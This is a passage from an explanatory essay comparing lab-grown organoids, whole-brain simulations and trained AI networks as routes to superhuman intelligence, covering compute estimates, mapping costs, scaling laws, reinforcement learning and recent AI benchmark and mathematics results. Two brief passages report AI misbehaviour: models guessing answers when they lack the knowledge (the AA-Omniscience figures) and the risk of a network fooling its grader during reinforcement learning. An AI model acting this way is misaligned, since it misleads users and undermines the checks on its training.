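Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who studies the ethics of the biosciences, doubts that a large number of neurons would achieve much by itself, even if engineers solved the oxygen problem and grew 86 billion of them in a tank. In Live Science's *Lab-grown minibrains will be used as ‘biological hardware’ to create new biocomputers* (2023), he says that a million cut stones piled together would probably be "just a pile of cut stones" and not Chartres Cathedral. He points out that organoids lack a brain's organisation, many of its cell types and its constant exchange with a body.

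Smirnova and colleagues would accept much of this. They call for richer mixtures of cells, sensors and training as well as more tissue, and they say that present organoids lack the circuits for higher brain functions. But Greely's objection applies to some of their arithmetic. They estimate that an organoid one three-millionth the size of a brain could theoretically store 800 megabytes, which is the brain's estimated capacity divided by three million. This assumes that memory capacity is proportional to the amount of tissue. A brain stores memories in an organised network, so a random piece of it would not contain a proportional share of usable memories.

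Young neurons migrate, connect and form regions without anyone directing each cell. Organoid experiments suggest that cells develop on schedule and take on many of their identities without outside help, but need outside signals to form a brain's layout. An embryo supplies those signals in the right order over months. Biologists can reproduce a few of them, and Arlotta, quoted by Whalen in The Debrief, says there is still much to learn about how the embryo does this.

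A body could be biological, robotic or simulated. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that walked using the rhythms of an organoid, and a plan to connect retinal organoids to tissue from the thalamus and cortex so that light could shape the tissue's development. Karl Wahlin, who studies retinal organoids, told the workshop that "it is the input that makes the brain work". The timing of input also matters. When a baby cannot see because of cataracts and surgeons remove them too late, the child's vision never fully recovers, because the visual cortex developed without normal input. Neurons that matured in a tank without input might be similarly hard to train afterwards.

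Education is the requirement furthest from being demonstrated. A person spends roughly 100,000 waking hours growing up, while a culture that lives for six months has fewer than 4,400 hours. The long-lived organoids show that tissue could last for years, but it would also have to retain what it learned, and the organoids that balanced a pole lost their training within 45 minutes.

If all of this worked, the most likely result would be something like a human brain, with roughly human abilities and a childhood of normal length. Engineers could try to exceed human abilities by growing more tissue than a human has, which would bring longer delays and bulkier wiring, or by giving the tissue a better architecture. Nobody has a plan for a brain better than the one human development reliably produces.

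## How much computing does a brain do, and what do full-size simulations show?

A simulated brain avoids the hardest problems of growing tissue because it needs no oxygen or blood vessels. It does need a fast enough computer and a detailed enough description of a brain. Computers are probably fast enough already, and in 2026 a supercomputer ran a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. That network showed no sign of thinking, most likely because nobody knows how a human brain is wired.

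### Four estimates of the brain's computing power

Computer scientists often measure computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, assuming someone already had the right software. He did not try to find the minimum, so a better design might need fewer.

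Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of modelling the signals between neurons. The basic event is a spike arriving at a synapse:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per arriving spike

His summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives these inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
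| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One operation is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's total, and 100 would leave room for complications. The program also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Allowing between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons gives the same range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run a model that tracks each neuron's ion channels, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

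Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning too, partly because many of the processes involved are slower than spikes. For similar reasons, he expects other forms of signalling, such as slow chemical messengers, to add little computation, even if they matter to thought. The estimate could be much too low if single neurons do more than these models assume. Simulating every neuron with the kind of many-layered artificial network that modellers needed to imitate one cortical cell could raise the total to about 10²¹. The estimate could also be too high, because many neurons may do overlapping work that a program could do once.

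The functional method starts with a part of the brain that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a billion calculations per second would match the retina, the neural tissue at the back of the eye. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, energy use, synapses or something else, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina does more than that. Artificial networks that predict the retina's actual output use far more computation, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight because the retina is unusually specialised and the networks may use more computation than necessary.

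Carlsmith's limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on how much the brain computes. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of useful operations per second. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive. His fourth approach, the communication method, uses how much information moves around the brain as evidence of how much it computes. He had not checked the estimates it produces and mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

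Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. A single high-end AI chip can now do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. If Carlsmith is roughly right, a lack of raw computing speed no longer prevents people from building a machine that thinks as well as a person. The machine would also need enough memory and fast access to it. Creating the software takes additional computing. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions used a billion times as many operations in training as it needs to label one picture. An emulation would avoid this training by copying what a brain has already learned.

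### Dettmers's higher figure

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, arrived at a much higher number in 2015. He gave each of 86 billion neurons 10,000 synapses and 250 dendrite branches, and updated the simulation 200 times per second. He also multiplied by five twice, because the effects of earlier signals linger for about five updates at both synapses and branches:

86 billion × 200 × 10,000 × 250 × 5 × 5 ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s

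Dettmers thought even this estimate was too low, because neurons also process information in other ways, such as by changing which genes they use. He concluded that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in 2021 that the formula multiplies quantities that it should add. It counts every pairing of a synapse with a branch, but each synapse sits on only one branch and affects distant branches at most through its combined effect with its neighbours. A program also doesn't have to reprocess the last five updates each time, since it can keep a running total that already reflects them. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment. These corrections lower the figure about 50,000-fold, which would bring it within Carlsmith's range, although Byrnes offered them as an objection, not an estimate.

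Byrnes also argued that complicated biology need not take much computation to match. Neuroscientists have struggled for generations to understand the circuits that produce rhythms in the brain, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. This is a good reply if the aim is to match what a brain can do, but it helps less with emulating a particular brain, because the programmer would first have to know which details are safe to leave out.

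Dettmers did not lower the estimate, and by 2021 he was arguing that physical limits make artificial general intelligence impossible on classical computers. Neural networks on these computers now do research-level mathematics, which counts against such a strong claim.

### Networks the size of a brain

In 2025, researchers in the United States and Japan used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that the simulated neurons had branches like those of real cells, and that the program tracked the voltage and the flow of ions along them. The simulation showed the cortex at rest.

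A group that includes the Jülich Research Centre in Germany is aiming for a network the size of the human cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the team demonstrated that the German supercomputer JUPITER could run 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but this was a projection. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a network of 230 million randomly connected neurons, their largest, on the Italian machine Leonardo. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, expects large networks to do qualitatively different things from small ones. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex is more cautious, and distinguishes a simulation the size of a brain from a simulation of the brain.

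Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, they used about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), and the network ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. Simulating five minutes of brain activity therefore took about ten hours. To make this possible, the team gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

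*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the usual figures for a human brain, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is 24 times Carlsmith's central figure.

The network's wiring is mostly statistical. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and used MRI scans to decide how many neurons to put in each. A second type of scan, which detects how water moves along nerve fibres, gave the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. The program used those probabilities to choose individual connections at random, then gave each one a random strength and delay. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds its inputs to a total that gradually decays, and fires if the total crosses a threshold.

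Feng and colleagues set out to reproduce the activity of a resting brain, both healthy and with epilepsy. They plot the spikes of 5,638 neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. The healthy version fires steadily and evenly, while the epileptic version fires more irregularly and in clusters. The team reports no perception, behaviour or problem-solving. The network cannot learn, because its synapses never change. The team left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too weak to set learning rules for a whole brain.

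The main computation took about 2,900 seconds. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity this covered, so CerebroSim's speed relative to a living brain is unknown. This also makes the comparison with Carlsmith's figure loose, since he counts operations per second of brain activity and Feng and colleagues count operations per second of computer time. The run used about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which would be enough for nearly 20 hours of human thought at Carlsmith's central figure.

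Having as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, and plenty of computation, is therefore not enough for human cognition. This is consistent with Carlsmith's estimate, which assumes the right software. But it is evidence against the idea that a large enough network of neurons will begin to think by itself, at least when its wiring is mostly random and it cannot learn.

CerebroSim also shows why FLOP/s is an incomplete measure. The program did only about 1% of the arithmetic its processors could theoretically do, largely because a spike's targets are scattered across the computer's memory and fetching them takes longer than the calculation. To save memory, CerebroSim can recreate a neuron's synapses from a random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works only because the synapses never change, so a simulated brain that learned would have to store the changes.

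How much detail a simulation needs to reproduce thinking is also unknown. Fugaku did almost 3,000 times as many operations per second for each neuron as LineShine did. Simulating 86 billion neurons at Fugaku's rate per neuron would take about 30 times the theoretical peak speed of the processors that ran CerebroSim. The extra computing would be wasted if thinking does not depend on such detail.

### A fly with real wiring

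A much smaller simulation has come closer to reproducing what a brain does. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of the fruit fly's brain that uses its actual wiring, which other scientists had spent five years mapping.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Where the wiring came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 54.5 million | a real fly's brain, traced neuron by neuron |
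| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | databases of mouse cells and connections |
| Test network on Leonardo | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | random |
| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | inferred from a scan of one of the researchers |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | random, guided by scans |

The Berkeley team sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the wiring. Schons reports that the resulting firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced the brain activity behind single acts of feeding and grooming. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* notes that the model's neurons were leaky integrate-and-fire units. CerebroSim uses the same kind of unit, but about 600,000 times as many. The fly model does more with fewer units because its connections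 come from an animal that could already feed and groom itself.

The model is still far from a complete fly. The researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with feeding, and the model did not fly, court or learn. Researchers have since used the fly's wiring to drive a simulated body, but that version cannot form memories either.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that a wiring diagram may not be enough to emulate a nervous system. Biologists mapped the worm's 302 neurons in the 1980s, but no one has completely emulated it yet. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are but reveal little about their chemistry, which affects how strongly one neuron influences another, so researchers also need recordings from living animals. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while the animal is held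 still.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes produce the behavior. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

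### What it would cost to map a brain

The standard way to map a brain is to cut it into very thin slices, photograph them under an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, but people have to correct its mistakes. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that imaging a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would cost $200 million to $300 million and that correcting the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The project would take up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, attributes more than 95% of the cost to this proofreading.

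Schons now considers a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. This lower cost depends on three recent inventions. A polymer swells the tissue to 20 times its normal size, so the connections are visible under cheaper light microscopes. Protein labels developed by E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour, and an AI program from Google does much of the proofreading. The figure is still a forecast, because nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain.

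Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent maps of larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the human total below $100 billion. That may be optimistic for human brains, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons.

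*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one present-day electron microscope would take 80 years to scan a mouse brain, and that a human brain has 2,400 times the volume. At that rate, scanning a human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years, or almost two centuries with a thousand microscopes. Mapping a human brain therefore depends on much faster imaging as well as cheaper proofreading.

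Specialists expect the first emulations of simple animals fairly soon and a human one much later. Schons, who found the idea absurd in 2023, now thinks that emulations of fruit flies or larval fish could arrive within years and a human emulation probably within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades and reports that scientists see it as a matter of "when, not if". These forecasts come from people close to the field, who may be more hopeful than most neuroscientists. But AI has already made proofreading much cheaper and could speed up other steps. It would probably help least with recording, where the main difficulty is getting instruments to billions of living neurons without damaging them.

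### Making an emulation better than the original

Even a perfect emulation would be no cleverer than the original, so developers would have to speed it up, copy it or enlarge it.

Simulations of small networks already run faster than living tissue. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a specialised machine that simulates a standard model of a small piece of cortex at 20 times its natural speed. Larger networks are slower. Golosio and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to simulate each second of activity in a model of the macaque's visual cortex with 4 million neurons, and the Fudan network took 120 seconds.

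This is difficult partly because simulated spikes have to arrive on time. Suppose the shortest delay between two neurons is 0.1 milliseconds. At 10,000 times natural speed, the rate in Bostrom's example of a fast mind, a processor would have 10 nanoseconds to deliver that spike, and light travels only 3 metres in that time. A message between two neighbouring LineShine nodes takes about 1,070 nanoseconds, which would limit the simulation to roughly 90 times natural speed. Engineers could do better by putting nearby neurons on the same chip, because signals between distant parts of the brain have longer delays. But a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a person would still need a far more compact computer than today's supercomputers.

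Copying would be easier, because an emulation, like a trained network, is a file. A thousand copies of a good engineer could begin work without further education, but hardware would limit their number. Schons estimates that a human-sized simulation would need about 20,000 GPUs even with the simplest possible neurons, so a thousand copies would need 20 million.

Enlarging an emulation is the least certain of these options. Simulated axons take up no room, and a programmer can give them any delay, so the limits that wiring places on a living brain would largely disappear. Developers could add neurons to a region or join two emulations with as many connections as a corpus callosum has. But nobody knows which additions would make a brain cleverer, and some might well disrupt it. Developers could at least experiment by saving a copy before each change and restoring it if the change did harm.

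Some people hope that emulations could provide large amounts of human thinking that we already have reason to trust, just as other AI systems are becoming very powerful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines whether this is realistic. Timing is a serious obstacle, because a human emulation is probably decades away and trained networks have already surpassed people in some fields.

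## Where have trained networks passed people, and why could they go further?

Trained networks have overtaken people in several fields without anyone first mapping a brain. In November 2026, one did much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet models of the same generation often guess when they don't know a fact, and they do some office work less well than an ordinary employee. Much of this unevenness comes from how these networks learn.

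### How a network gains ability

A language model first learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if p was 100% and about 2.3 if p was 10%. Training lowers the average loss.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 networks and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. For a network with N parameters and D training tokens, the expected loss is

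L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant 1.69 represents the part of text that no network could predict. The other two terms shrink slowly as the network and its training data grow. Halving the parameter term takes about eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

The formula implies that a larger network is partly wasted without more data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Its predicted loss is 1.94, and it did better than Gopher on most tests.

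Later work has kept the general shape of this law but not its exact numbers. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reconstructed the data and found that the published constants fitted it poorly, although the advice to use about 20 tokens per parameter held up. Developers now often train small networks on far more data than that, because small networks cost less to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. It is also hard to tell from the loss which skills a network has, and the supply of good human writing is limited. For these reasons, developers have increasingly worked on what comes after this first stage.

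The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a problem many times and a grader scores the attempts. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics question are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the average is 0.25. In one common method, the program makes each right answer more likely in proportion to how far it scored above the average (0.75), and each wrong answer less likely in proportion to how far it scored below (0.25). This procedure doesn't depend on how well people do, so the network can become better than the human examples it learned from. But it needs a grader that the network cannot fool. It also needs at least some attempts to succeed, because a network that fails all 16 times learns nothing about what works.

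Models trained this way also learn to reason at length before they answer. A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation on a hard problem. Along the way, it can also notice a mistake and try another approach. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on a test made of small, unfamiliar games. The total cost was also lower at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves to finish each game.

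### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. It is one of seven problems, each worth $1 million, that the mathematician Alain Connes called "totally inaccessible to computers" in 2000. On 6 October OpenAI released 719 papers in which the same model solved at least 372 other long-standing problems.

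The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is another of the seven. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis states that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it after about six weeks of work with Claude, the company's model.

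Alpöge chose the direction of the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge describes starting from two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and guiding Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of advances. For example, it worked out how many theta lifts, which transfer highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, the proof has to chain together: a sum of length X needs a chain of length √X. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" towards the end, and does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

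The original proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, so nobody could have read it in full. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day using several independent checking programs, and that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks. Others have since compressed the code to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

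An earlier result suggests that expert guidance is not always necessary. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis in August. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which checked one another's work and found a partial result. Claude made all the mathematical choices. But the partial result was far weaker than a proof, so Alpöge's guidance may have made a large difference in November.

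People contributed even less to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its argument on 16 October and verified it in Lean the next day. Its algorithm counts all the solutions of a formula, which is harder than finding one. Anthropic published a separate refutation on the same day as OpenAI and says its model found the central algorithm with no human input. Researchers posted simpler versions within days.

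Russell Impagliazzo helped propose the hypothesis 25 years ago. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), he says that AI will now do most of the solving and people will be left to verify and explain, perhaps only until next year.

Mathematicians value explanations as much as solutions. Hugo Duminil-Copin and 27 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a statement warning of solutions detached from human understanding. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the fluid equations, told Mint that OpenAI's 166-page paper on them was "a bit of a Frankenstein". This is a fair criticism of the writing, but the problem is still solved. AI may also do more than recombine what people already knew. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but at first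 glance thought that Alpöge and Claude's proof used completely different ones.

This ability may not extend to fields where answers are harder to check. Marcus, in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, argues that mathematics is a special case because software can check a proof and generate endless practice problems with correct answers, while nobody can verify a military strategy in the same way. Reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked, which also explains why models are so good at programming. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Physics falls in between, because a theory can be mathematically sound and still fail an experiment. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without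 producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

The special case is still quite large, because many valuable tasks, such as designing a chip or making a chemical, have results that someone can test. Those tests may take longer and cost more than checking a proof.

### Storms, software and unfamiliar games

Weather forecasting is a good example because forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, where human experts weigh many models. In the 2026 season up to early September, DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted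 their strength about as well.

In software, the best-known measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

| Model | Released | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
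| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is longer than a normal working day, but METR's range for it is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Three months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks of about 16 hours and reached the upper limit of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November abilities were still rising and becoming harder to measure.

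These tasks are neater than most real work. Each has a clear goal and a result that a program can check, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing and deal with other people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart implies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, on actual tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

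ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles situations it has not encountered before. Each environment is a simple game without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps past reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
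| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and summarises long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best standard score. Memory evidently mattered more here than thinking longer about each move.

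The adapted score seems fair for a comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects software built specifically for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By the adapted score, GPT-6 Astra has passed the typical person, since it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

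### Where the models are still weak

Models often answer when they should admit that they do not know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions that it could not answer correctly. The October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so trained networks can avoid a high rate. The rate should be read alongside a score for knowledge, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

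Trained networks are also uneven at judging what a person wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz collects users' opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra and finds them mostly negative, though several people praise its mathematics. At the media company Every, a team of 30 tried it on their normal work, and nobody switched to it. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit what reinforcement learning would produce, because it is hard to score automatically whether an answer gave someone what they needed.

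Models are also weaker on longer and more expensive projects. METR asked six models to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already spent almost two years speeding up. People need about $2,500 worth of work for each further improvement of 1%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and that two older models made no real progress. The best models were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. Newer models may well do better, but the result matches METR's earlier finding that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) do best on small jobs and lose their lead as the jobs get bigger.

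Trained networks are getting better at physical work, but some of their achievements are still tasks that most adults find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on a robotics test called Ember-0, twice the previous record. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that robots controlled by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. On a simulated two-armed robot, the same language model beat most systems built specifically to control robots, although nobody had trained it for many of the tasks.

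Trained networks also need far more data than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, and Meta's 15 trillion tokens are about 100,000 times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a child also learns by seeing and touching things, and no child learns the contents of a whole library. Networks need most of this data for their initial training. Once trained, a model can learn a new game from very few attempts, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

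Most of what a model learns while working is temporary. Its parameters normally stay fixed after release, so new knowledge has to stay in the text it is working with or in notes it can look up later. An employee, by contrast, gets better at a job over months through practice that nobody could easily write down. The gap between the two columns for ARC-AGI-3 gives some idea of how much a model loses when it has to rely on its notes, even within a single game.

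### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, has explained why digital networks could outgrow living ones. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he distinguishes two ways to build a learning machine. In a digital computer, the learned weights are separate from the hardware. If one chip fails, another can run the same weights and behave the same way, so the knowledge is effectively immortal. In mortal computation, what a system has learned works only in the hardware that learned it, and is lost when that hardware breaks down.

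Mortal hardware can use very little energy. In an analogue circuit, a voltage x across a component with conductance w produces a current wx, and currents that meet in a wire add up, which gives a unit's weighted sum. A digital chip has to switch many transistors to do the same multiplication. But no two analogue components are exactly alike, so each circuit's weights must be trained to suit its own irregularities and would be wrong for any other circuit. Brains and neural cultures are also mortal in this sense.

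This makes teaching slow. A person cannot copy synapse strengths into someone else's head, and instead has to say or do things that the other person then tries to imitate. Hinton estimates that a sentence conveys only about 100 bits. Identical digital networks can share what they learn directly. Suppose K copies each study different data, and copy number k calculates that the weights w should change in the direction −gₖ. After a small step of size η, every copy then uses the same new weights:

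w_new = w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

Each copy has now learned a little from the data that all of them studied. If each copy has a trillion parameters, an exchange involves about a trillion numbers. Hinton thinks this sharing is the main reason a digital system can know thousands of times more than any one person, even with fewer connections than a brain.

The argument is sound for training, where companies already pool learning across thousands of processors in this way. It applies less well after a model is released. A million copies may talk to a million different people, but their weights do not usually change as a result, so there is nothing to pool. If developers let the copies learn separately for months, averaging their weights might not work, because the weights may have become too different to combine and new learning can overwrite old. Pooling what copies learn after release is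 a real possibility, but nobody has yet shown it at scale.

Copying is useful even without pooled learning. A university needs decades to produce 60 mathematicians, while Claude could start 60 copies of itself at once for Sumner's experiment. But copies share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them may all miss something that someone in a varied group would notice.

People can also pay to run a digital system faster. Claude Fable 5.2 runs two and a half times as fast for twice the price, while a brain's much slower axons can't be sped up in any comparable way. Models can process far more information at once than human working memory can hold. Some accept about a million tokens of text, enough for several long novels.

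Size is the remaining advantage. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 whose weights are public, has about a trillion parameters, roughly one for every hundred synapses in a human brain. Developers can spread a larger network over more chips, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain. They still have to pay for the chips and find the data and electricity, and the scaling law predicts that each further improvement in loss will require more resources than the last.

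### What the brain does more cheaply

Training a large network takes far more energy than a human brain uses in growing to adulthood. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took about 31 million hours of processor time on chips rated at 700 watts. That is around 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, so the same energy would run more than 6,000 brains for that long.

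The comparison changes once a network is in use, because one training run serves every copy. Spread over 100 million users, the 21.6 million kilowatt-hours used in training would come to about 0.2 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in 11 hours. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person who needed ten minutes to write the same answer would use more energy than the machine. A model that reasons for hours uses far more than one that answers a short question, so whether the person or the machine uses less energy depends on the task.

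Energy use is therefore a weak reason to expect a ceiling on trained networks, at least while people are willing to build power stations for them. It is a better reason to study brains, which show that a design can use much less energy. The same is true of data. If networks could learn from as few examples as a child does, engineers could train them in fields where records are scarce or every trial is expensive, and where people are often still ahead.

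### By task, by field or in general

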